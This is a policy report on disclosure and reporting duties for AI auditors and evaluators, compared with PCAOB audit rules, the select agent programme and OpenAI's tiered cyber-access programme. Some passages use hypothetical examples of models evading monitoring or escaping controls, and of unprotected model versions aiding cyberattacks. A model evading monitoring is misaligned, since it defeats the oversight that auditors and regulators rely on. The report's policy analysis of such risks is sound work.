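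The board argued that it needed to know if a big firm was about to collapse, because hundreds of companies might suddenly need a new auditor. At the time, it often learned about mergers, staff cuts and cyberattacks only because firms chose to mention them. A companion rule would have required larger firms to publish figures on matters such as partners' workloads, staff turnover and training.

The rules needed the SEC's approval, which they never got. The PCAOB withdrew both in February 2025 after discussions with the SEC, which had come under new leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025). The AICPA, which had warned that the requirements would harm investors and capital markets, welcomed the decision, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement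 metrics*. Other critics had argued that investors might misunderstand the information. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a firm's staff turnover without context, but it is a poor reason to oppose confidential reports to the regulator.

The board has also become weaker. In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, according to CFO Dive. Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reported that the board planned to shrink its staff by 47, to 817. In August, the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

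One new duty has survived in a weaker form. Under the QC 1000 standard, audit firms must evaluate their own quality-control systems every year and report the results to the PCAOB. The board voted to relax the standard in September 2026, and the SEC approved the changes in November. The standard takes effect on December 15 (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*). Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on these systems and review individual audits mainly to check whether the systems work.

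### What depends on settled accounting standards?

Much of what auditors file would make sense even in a field with no agreed standards. A regulator can collect a firm's client list, the name of the person in charge, the firm's sources of revenue or notice of a resignation without deciding what a good audit looks like. California's planned registry of AI auditors can use these filing requirements.

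Inspections are harder to copy for AI auditors. PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* describes them as tests of whether firms comply with PCAOB standards and other professional requirements. An inspector can say that an auditor should have confirmed a bank balance or counted the stock in a warehouse, because the profession broadly agrees on what evidence an audit opinion needs. There is much less agreement about how many tests an AI auditor should run before concluding that a model won't help someone build a weapon. Without a standard, a "deficiency" may only mean that the inspector would have done the audit differently. Inspectors could still check whether an AI auditor followed its own procedures, as Logothetis wants for accounting firms, but that wouldn't show whether the procedures were any good.

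Section 10A also relies on a settled idea of what is material. An accountant can compare a hidden $40 million loss with a company's $200 million profit, but there is no similar calculation for a model that sometimes evades monitoring. Such a model would not necessarily involve an illegal act either, so a rule copied from Section 10A might not require a report. Article 12's test, which asks whether the company's survival is threatened, would be no better, since a dangerous model could be very profitable.

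Counting clients works for audits of company accounts because those audits are similar enough to count together and there are thousands of public companies. But only a handful of AI developers are large enough to need an audit under Illinois's law, so one firm could audit all of them and still be more than 90 clients short of the PCAOB's higher tier.

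## What should AI auditors report, and to whom?

AI auditors have too few clients to be tiered by client count, so their tiers have to depend on something else, such as how dangerous the client's models are or what access the auditor has to them. The laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026 make little use of either criterion. In both states the auditor gives its findings to the company that pays it, and the government usually learns of them only if the company passes them on.

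### What California will collect

From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" to register. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, widened that term to cover any audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks a developer's compliance with California's frontier AI law must therefore register, even though that law does not require an audit. An evaluator that only measures whether a model can write malicious code probably does not have to register, because it isn't checking compliance.

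To register, an auditor gives its name, contact details and certifications, the California laws under which it conducts audits, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also submits its standard operating procedure, which must refer to the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The state publishes all of this, and the auditor has 90 days to update it after a material change.

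The operating procedure is the most useful item because a customer could learn from it, before hiring an auditor, whether the firm runs its own tests or only reads its clients' policies. But auditors may redact trade secrets from the procedure, and some will probably say their tests are trade secrets.

The form does not require an auditor to disclose who owns it, who its clients are or what they pay. A filing therefore would not show whether an auditor earns 90% of its revenue from one developer. Accounting firms, by contrast, have to list their public-company clients every year.

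Under this law, the auditor's findings go only to the client, which doesn't have to show them to anyone, even if they are damning. The report must cover the scope and results of the audit, possible remedies for each deficiency, and anything the auditor could not examine. The auditor keeps the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years. The state agency can obtain information if it investigates a complaint about the auditor, so these records will matter mainly after something has gone wrong.

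AB 1405 has fairly strict rules on auditors' independence before and during an audit, but weaker ones afterwards. Auditors may not review their own work, and nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had a significant role at the client in what is being audited. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law forbids this only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could give a client a favourable report and take a job there as soon as the audit ends.

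Licensed accountants must register too, but they can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead. This should make it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market.

An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration after a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. The statute protects an auditor's employees if they report that their firm is breaking these rules, but not an auditor that breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn the state about a client's model.

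### California's verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. It creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The same state agency must publish the criteria for this status by January 1, 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must describe its qualifications and methods. It can charge the companies it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

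Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year. The report must summarise the IVO's methods and describe any changes in its funding or governance that could affect its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security information if it explains why. This is more than the registry requires, but the IVO does not have to disclose what it found in any audit, so legislators could remain unaware that it had examined a dangerous model.

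No developer has to hire an IVO. If a model harms someone, a court can consider that the developer had an audit under a standard identified through the new law, although the audit does not settle the case. This gives developers a reason to hire an IVO, but also to prefer one that is likely to approve their models.

An earlier version of SB 813 had two levels of standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The minimum level would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced level would have recognised systems that substantially exceeded it. The enacted law has no such levels.

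### Illinois relies on the client

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in May, sets out the details of the state's yearly audits of large frontier developers. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks and public reports, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report also names everyone who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and carries the lead auditor's signature.

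The clause requires the auditor to check whether the developer followed its safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it.

The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. This could be difficult for a firm that also checks the developer's compliance with California law, because California requires auditors to keep the evidence for their conclusions for ten years.

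Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from the public records law, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, though the text doesn't specify how.

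Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model without running a required security test. The developer could black out the finding, arguing that it reveals a weakness to hackers. Officials would see that something was missing, and normally the reason given, but the audit clause doesn't assign anyone outside the company to judge whether that reason is good enough.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | Illinois |
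|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor tells the state | Its identity, services and methods | Its methods and changes in its funding or governance | Nothing directly |
| What the client must pass to the state | Nothing | Nothing | A redacted audit report |
| Do the duties grow with the stakes? | No | No, auditors choose whether to apply | Only large frontier developers need an audit |

A two-person firm that checks recruitment software will file the same California form as a firm that audits one of the world's most capable models. Illinois bases the duties on the developer's size, but the auditor's client must do most of the reporting.

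### What would the federal proposals add?

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would require more extensive audits of the largest developers. A large developer would have to hire a compliance auditor on much the same terms as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer followed its own plan and whether its safeguards were adequate.

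The IVO would report in several stages:

1. At least every six months, it sends an assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. It describes any limits on its access, and a senior official certifies that the report leaves out nothing material.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any problems. The IVO then has seven days to say whether those steps are adequate, and the developer must send that opinion to the department.
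3. If new information shows that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, the IVO tells the department and the developer within seven days.
4. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

The developer could redact the public version but not the department's copy. If federal or participating state officials thought a public redaction was too broad, the department would have 30 days to review it. This would largely solve the problem with Illinois's audit clause.

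The July bill deals less convincingly with careless IVOs. It would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. The reason for this protection is that a firm with 40 employees could hardly pay for a billion-dollar disaster, but it would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But officials might not discover the failure until after a disaster.

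Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the new version with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a private auditor would not have to report its own client.

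Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each covered developer regularly and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This is close to the FRONTIER Act's rule on urgent reports. The two bills differ more in what happens after a report. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement.

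A rule that covers only imminent risks would miss many problems. For example, an auditor might discover that a developer has stopped checking whether its models evade monitoring, which may not put anyone in immediate danger. The government could learn of such a discovery through the FRONTIER Act's seven-day reports if it undermined an earlier assessment. Baker Botts mentions no similar duty in Anthropic's draft.

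Some developers will have outside auditors well before Congress acts. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. The commitments CNA describes do not require the auditors to report to the government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

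### What did the auditor see, and what can it publish?

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. One might ask a developer's managers whether a model has ever escaped its controls, while another searches the records. If both report finding no such incident, readers should trust the second report more, but they can do so only if each auditor describes the evidence it examined.

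*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The two upper levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

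An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and that a conclusion lapse when those conditions change. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits, but this advice would make it harder for auditors to oversell their work.

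In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works at OpenAI within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organization to delay publication.

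The value of companies' rights to redact and delay reports depends on how they use them. If METR found that a model had evaded monitoring in 12 of 400 tests, a narrow redaction might hide how the monitor works but leave in the test results. A delay can make a report much less useful if the developer has replaced the model by the time the report is published. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating when they finished the report and how long the company asked them to wait.

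These agreements are also contracts, so a developer that disliked a report could offer worse terms next time. A right to publish set by law would be more secure. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) proposes that evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report and say whether the redactions were appropriate. An evaluator could then warn readers, without revealing the details, that a developer had hidden something important.

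### A schedule in three tiers

A regulator could build a tiered system largely from parts of these laws and proposals. An auditor's duties would depend on whom it audits and what access it has, so a small auditor could be in the highest tier.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the auditor reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Anyone who audits compliance with AI laws | Identity, laws covered, methods and the person responsible for each audit | The public |
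| Frontier | Auditors of large frontier developers | Fees, owners, staff moves, limits on access, the full audit report, corrections to it, and the end of the engagement | The regulator, with a redacted version for the public |
| Restricted access | Outsiders who test models with safeguards reduced or removed | Imminent dangers, a security plan, and any theft or misuse of the model | The regulator, in confidence |

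The basic tier is close to California's registry. Officials need an auditor's name and contact details to investigate complaints, and customers need to know its methods and the laws it covers to choose a suitable firm. Naming a responsible person makes it harder for someone to do poor work under one company name and start again under another. California's 90-day deadline for updates is reasonable because these facts change slowly. Asking for much more would discourage small firms from auditing ordinary products, where a bad audit usually does limited harm.

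Each item in the frontier tier would help officials to judge a different threat to the audit:

- Fees show whether the auditor can afford to lose the client. The regulator needs the amounts, but the public needs only the share of the auditor's revenue that comes from the client.
- A list of owners can reveal an investor with a stake in both companies. Illinois prohibits the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the wording does not clearly cover a shared investor.
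- Staff moves in both directions can show that a developer regularly hires the people who audit it. Auditors could report moves for two years after an audit, which would cover the period that California leaves open.
- Limits on access tell officials how much weight to give the conclusions. The auditor should list the requests that the developer refused, and state the level of assurance if the field adopts a common scale.
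- The full report should go to the regulator and the developer at the same time, as in the FRONTIER Act, so that the client cannot remove a finding before officials see it.
- A correction within seven days would stop officials from relying on a conclusion that the auditor no longer believes.
- A notice when the engagement ends, with the reason, would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a critical auditor quietly.

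The restricted-access tier covers people who could do harm with the models they are testing. A model without safeguards may explain how to carry out an attack that the public version would refuse to discuss. Someone who steals an evaluator's password may get the same help, however large or small the evaluator is. Anthropic's framework would require outsiders with this kind of access to maintain security in proportion to the damage a breach could cause. Evaluators should give the regulator their security plan before the work starts and report a theft within 24 hours, because the thief could use the model immediately.

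These testers are also well placed to discover an urgent danger, so they should have to report one directly within 72 hours, the period in both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. An auditor that only reads documents often cannot tell how serious a danger is. It should be free to warn the regulator, with protection from lawsuits if it acts in good faith, but penalising it for failing to recognise the danger would be harsh.

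The highest tier should include evaluators who do not certify compliance, many of whom fall outside California's registry. It should also apply when the developer is small, because the danger comes from the model.

### How would one audit work?

Suppose a firm called Alder, with 30 employees, agrees in March 2029 to audit a large frontier developer for $2.4 million. Alder is already on the public register. Its annual revenue will be $6 million, so it tells the regulator that 40% of it will come from this client. It also reports that one investor owns 15% of Alder and 3% of the developer, and that a member of the audit team worked for the developer until 14 months ago.

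California's 12-month rule would allow that person to take part, but with this information the regulator could still ask Alder to keep the former employee away from work on their old team.

Alder requests a year of records on how the developer's staff use an unreleased model but receives only six months, and it will have to disclose this in its report. Alder also wants to test a version of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, which puts it in the restricted-access tier. Alder sends the regulator a plan before the developer gives the testers access, showing who will use the model, on which computers, and how Alder will record what they do.

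At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, May 8, the testers confirm that a faulty setting has given some ordinary customers access to the same unprotected version, which can help plan a serious cyberattack. Alder tells the developer immediately and must inform the regulator by 10 a.m. on Friday. The developer corrects the setting that afternoon, but Alder still has to report because officials may need to find out who used the unprotected version before the correction.

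Alder completes its audit on June 29 and sends the full report to the regulator and the developer. The developer publishes a redacted copy on July 29, and Alder adds a short statement on whether the redactions were fair.

Under the state laws passed so far, Alder could report all of this to the developer alone. California would not require anyone to send the findings to the state. Illinois officials might first hear about the faulty setting on July 29, 82 days after Alder confirmed it, and even then the developer might have redacted that part for security reasons. If nobody had used the model to cause serious harm, the developer probably would not have had to file an incident report either.

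### Is it too early for duties on auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition testified in favour of the bill, saying that businesses would not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI.

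Ellerveld's comparison partly supports Bennett, since accountants broadly agree on how to audit accounts. But most of the schedule covers facts that auditors can report without such agreement, such as their owners and fees or a client's refusal to provide records.

Bennett's objection is stronger against anything that looks like a seal of approval. California must state prominently on the registry that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must also show their registration numbers in advertisements, and some customers will probably take this as a sign of quality.

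Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules to work. It wants the government to set the goal, license competing organisations to find ways of testing for it, and revoke the licences of those whose work fails. This is a reasonable way to improve methods, but officials still need a way to tell that an auditor's work has failed before it leads to a disaster. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations, and called California's laws a small step towards one. Publishing audit methods would help by letting regulators compare them.

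### Would clients tell their auditors less?

NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that an "aggressive auditing regime" in a federal bill could put developers' trade secrets at risk, according to Roll Call. Employees could also be less open with auditors who have a duty to report to the government. An engineer might admit to a private consultant that a safety test was badly designed, but not to an auditor who will send the full report to a regulator.

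Keeping auditors' reports confidential would help protect trade secrets, and letting developers correct factual errors would make the process fairer. Requiring auditors to report refused requests would also give developers a reason to cooperate. Even with these measures, nervous engineers would probably be somewhat less candid with auditors.

A developer that needs an audit to comply with Illinois law must hire an auditor even if it dislikes the reporting rules, but one that only wants voluntary advice can avoid those rules by not hiring anyone. The duty to send the regulator a full report should therefore apply only to compulsory audits. The urgent-warning and security duties should also cover voluntary tests, because a stolen model is just as dangerous whatever the reason for the test.

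### Too few auditors, and too much choice

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests how few organisations can do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Anthropic's framework also says that a government agency could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. But the government would need to recruit many of the same experts, either by matching what AI companies pay or by offering another reason to join.

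The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire an IVO after the Commerce Department licensed one with capacity for the work. GAO would report every year on how many IVOs there were and whether they could meet demand.

New duties could make the shortage worse. Disclosing their fees and owners would cost evaluators little compared with a multimillion-dollar audit, but proper security could be too expensive for small firms. Developers could help by letting these firms test unprotected models on the developers' own secure computers, so the firms never have to store a copy.

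The shortage of auditors is also a reason to require disclosure of conflicts of interest rather than ban them all. If only four firms can audit a frontier model and three employ former staff of the developer, a strict ban could leave the developer with one choice. Disclosure would let the regulator exclude the people with the most serious conflicts and keep the rest.

As more auditors enter the market, developers will find it easier to choose a lenient one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Fathom's competing IVOs might develop better tests, but they might also compete by being lenient if developers choose among them. The disclosures in the frontier tier would show if a developer had changed auditors three times in four years, but would not prevent further changes.

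Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. Five developers who choose their own auditors can all pick the most lenient firm. If a regulator instead assigned each developer one of four qualified firms at random, the lenient firm would get an average of 1.25 of the five audits, and no developer could count on getting it.

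## What do users of dangerous materials and restricted AI models have to disclose now?

Like auditors, outside security teams and independent researchers use restricted AI models. They tell the AI company a good deal about themselves to get access, but they seldom have to tell a government anything. US law, by contrast, makes scientists who work with dangerous pathogens report to federal officials before they start, while they work and whenever something goes missing.

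### Registering to work with plague

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees laboratories that hold "select agents and toxins", listed organisms and poisons that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The programme operates under a law that Congress passed in 2002, the year after someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators.

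Under the regulations in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, as of August 2026, a private university that wants to study *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, may not possess it without a certificate of registration. The university's application describes the laboratory and the planned work, and lists the agents it wants and everyone who will have access to them. The university must also name a Responsible Official, who ensures that it follows the rules and must have a physical presence at the site. Regulators inspect the laboratory before they issue the certificate.

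The certificate covers one location, named agents and particular activities, and it lasts at most three years. The university must get approval before changing the work. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, officials approved 126 requests that year to add a new line of work and 551 to modify an existing one. The government therefore has a fairly current record of what each laboratory is doing.

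Every scientist who will have access also needs government approval. A person counts as having access if they could get hold of the agent, even if they never handle it. The FBI checks its records for anything that disqualifies the person by law, and approval lasts up to three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI's checks ruled out 18 people that year, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. If the university ends somebody's access, it must tell the programme immediately and explain why.

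These duties apply to users of any size. One person working alone needs a certificate for a single vial of plague bacteria, just as a national laboratory does. The programme is a licensing scheme with reporting duties, and getting a licence can be slow. Of the 15 new applications that officials considered in 2024, two dated from 2019.

### Transfers, inventories and losses

If the university obtains its plague sample from another laboratory, the government must authorise the transfer before the sample leaves. The authorisation expires after 30 days, or immediately if any of the facts it was based on change. The university has two business days to confirm that the sample has arrived. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the university must tell the programme at once. In 2024, officials approved 231 transfers, and laboratories completed 188.

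The university then keeps an inventory of everything in long-term storage, including where each sample came from, where it is now, who took it out and when they put it back. It keeps a separate record of who entered the laboratory and when. The university doesn't routinely send these records to the government, but officials can arrive without warning to inspect and copy them. Similarly, brokers keep records on large traders that the SEC sees only on request.

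Certain events, such as the arrival or departure of a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project), require a complete count of the affected samples. The count makes it harder for a departing scientist to take a sample unnoticed, and it stops a new one from inheriting somebody else's errors.

If a sample goes missing, the university must immediately tell the programme and law enforcement. It has to say what is missing, how much, and when and where it disappeared, then file a written report within seven days. The duty applies even if the sample turns up again. The university must also report any release that exposes a worker or gets past the laboratory's main containment.

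Laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts in 2024. The programme passed all nine losses to the FBI, and none of the releases made anyone ill. US banks file about as many reports on cash and suspicious transactions every six minutes as laboratories filed all year. Officials can look into every laboratory report because there are so few, which banking regulators could never do with theirs.

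### Why small amounts of toxin are exempt

The rules exempt small holdings of most listed toxins because toxins, unlike the bacteria that cause plague, can't multiply. The limits are lower for more dangerous toxins. A scientist can hold up to 500 milligrams of saxitoxin, a poison found in some shellfish, without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin.

The limit applies to the total that one principal investigator controls at any time, so investigators can't avoid it by reducing their stock before a measurement date. It doesn't apply to the institution as a whole, so five investigators in the same building could together hold five times the limit. The SEC's large-trader rule, by contrast, adds up the trades of companies under common control.

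Scientists who hold less than the limit still have some duties. Before giving any of the toxin to someone else, they must find out who the recipient is and why they need it, and keep a record of both. This is a know-your-customer rule for people who hold too little to have to register, and it applies only when they transfer the toxin. They must also report suspicious activity to the CDC.

Access to an AI model is more like possession of the bacterium. Someone with a working account can use the model repeatedly, so it would be hard to set a threshold below which access doesn't matter.

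### The extra duties in Tier 1

*Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (Federal Register, 2012) set out a higher tier, "Tier 1", for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Tier 1 includes plague, anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions had permission to hold a Tier 1 agent.

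The university must judge for itself whether each scientist is suitable before allowing access to plague bacteria, and must keep monitoring them afterwards. Scientists must report anything that might affect their own or a colleague's ability to work safely. The university must also train staff every year to recognise insider threats.

Physical security is stricter too. At least three barriers must stand between an intruder and the plague samples. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay the intruder until they arrive. For smallpox, the rules require a fourth barrier, and anyone with unescorted access must have a Top Secret security clearance.

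The anthrax letters help explain the emphasis on insiders, because the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist with authorised access at an Army laboratory. A records check can reveal a criminal conviction, but is much less useful against a trusted employee with a clean record. Colleagues may notice that something is wrong, although a duty to report each other could make some scientists hide their problems.

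Most of this extra information goes to the employer. The government sees the university's written security plan but does not automatically receive every report that one scientist makes about another. Tier 1 therefore adds more to what the institution must do and know than to what it must tell officials.

### Does the programme work?

The programme reports that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made nobody in the general public ill. This is weak evidence that the rules prevented harm, because serious accidents and thefts would probably have been rare without them, and twenty years is a short time to judge protection against a rare catastrophe.

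GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found several weaknesses in how the programme was run. It was not fully independent of the laboratories it regulated, because some belonged to the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which ran the programme. It had never formally assessed which activities were the most dangerous, and some experts worried that inspectors were concentrating on the wrong ones. It also had too few trained staff and no joint plan for hiring more.

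The agencies have carried out all 11 of GAO's recommendations. The CDC and the Agriculture Department now lead inspections of each other's laboratories. By 2020, the programme was also using what laboratories reported to help decide which ones to inspect. It gave each institution one score based on its registration form, including its size and the agents it holds, and another based on its past violations.

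GAO's follow-up shows that the agencies changed their procedures, but not that laboratories became safer. In 2024, officials carried out 196 inspections, suspended or revoked no registrations, and told the FBI about 14 matters that might need investigation. The programme considers the small number of serious problems a sign that most laboratories follow the rules, but lenient inspectors could produce similar figures.

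The number of registered institutions fell from 276 at the time of GAO's review to 230 at the end of 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Some laboratories may have given up useful research because of the paperwork, but having fewer places that hold plague or anthrax is also a benefit.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

In January 2025, the government removed five agents from the select agent list, including three species of *Brucella*, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. These bacteria mainly infect livestock but can also make people ill. They were the three agents that institutions most often registered with the CDC in 2024, so removing them should noticeably reduce paperwork. A laboratory that held nothing else on the list no longer has to register.

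The list has also become stricter in places. Nipah virus, which can cause fatal inflammation of the brain, was an ordinary select agent in 2024 and is now in Tier 1. Officials have to review the list every two years, and they can tighten or loosen the rules for an agent.

In September 2026, the government proposed a new reporting duty, according to the article *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. Anyone who discovered that they had a select agent without a registration or an exemption would have to report it immediately on a new form. Someone could make such a discovery while clearing out an old freezer. In 2014, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a Maryland storage room.

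Clinical laboratories already have a similar duty. A hospital that finds plague in a patient's blood sample doesn't need to register, but it must report the discovery immediately and normally has seven days to destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. Officials received 1,484 such reports in 2024 from registered and unregistered laboratories. The proposed form would extend the principle to people who never expected to have a dangerous agent.

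Inspectors also have deadlines, which can help laboratories learn of faults and correct them sooner. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

AI companies have built access tiers without a law specifying how to design them. OpenAI's tiers apply to cybersecurity, where the same skills can help someone repair a computer system or break into it. A model that refuses every request to write attack code is safer, but less useful to a company that wants to test its own defences.

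OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access and illustrated them with a publicly known flaw in software that many websites use. When asked for code to exploit the flaw, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help find vulnerable systems instead. For a user with Trusted Access for Cyber, the same model wrote the attack code and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not attack a live website. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on a live target and demonstrated it on a test system.

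GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests, and OpenAI did not design it to be much more capable. The levels therefore depended on which safeguards OpenAI had relaxed, so a small security firm could need the highest level while a huge retailer needed only the lowest.

The programme's access levels are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak gives the differences between them:

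| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Businesses and other enterprises |
| Typical work | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Advanced tests of a system's defences, research into new weaknesses |
| GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Only with separate approval |

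The lists of models change quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026 and will remove it from its API on February 1, 2027, less than nine months later. Reviewing a list of pathogens every two years is sufficient because plague will be as dangerous in two years as it is today. A government list of restricted models would need much more frequent updates.

Daybreak covers only cybersecurity. Even a biologist with a select agent registration could not use it to get a model to answer more questions about plague.

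### What does an applicant tell OpenAI?

An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and prove their identity. They must also protect the account with a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy, so a thief who tricks them into revealing a password still can't log in. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026, to meet these security requirements.

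OpenAI may ask an organisation about its business, cybersecurity experience, planned defensive work and the accounts it will use. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval.

An organisation may go through a single check, after which its own administrators choose which employees get access. An employee could therefore use Daybreak Red without proving their identity to OpenAI. At the plague laboratory, by contrast, the FBI checks each scientist, because an institution's good reputation is weak evidence that everyone who works there can be trusted.

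Organisations also had more freedom over account security under the May rules. They could state that their own login system resisted phishing instead of adopting OpenAI's security settings. This is reasonable for a bank with a large security department, but it means OpenAI relies partly on the customer's word. As an additional safeguard, GPT-6 Cyber accepts programming requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen login would be much less useful to someone outside the customer's network.

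OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed, although the system sometimes lets the applicant try again. By contrast, a scientist whom the government denies access to select agents has 180 days to appeal. Private companies are normally free to choose their customers, but the lack of an appeal matters more as restricted models become necessary for some jobs.

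### What happens after approval?

After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular employees or projects, and in many cases the user must then select it for each request. This limits accidents, since an employee writing marketing copy will normally keep the standard safeguards.

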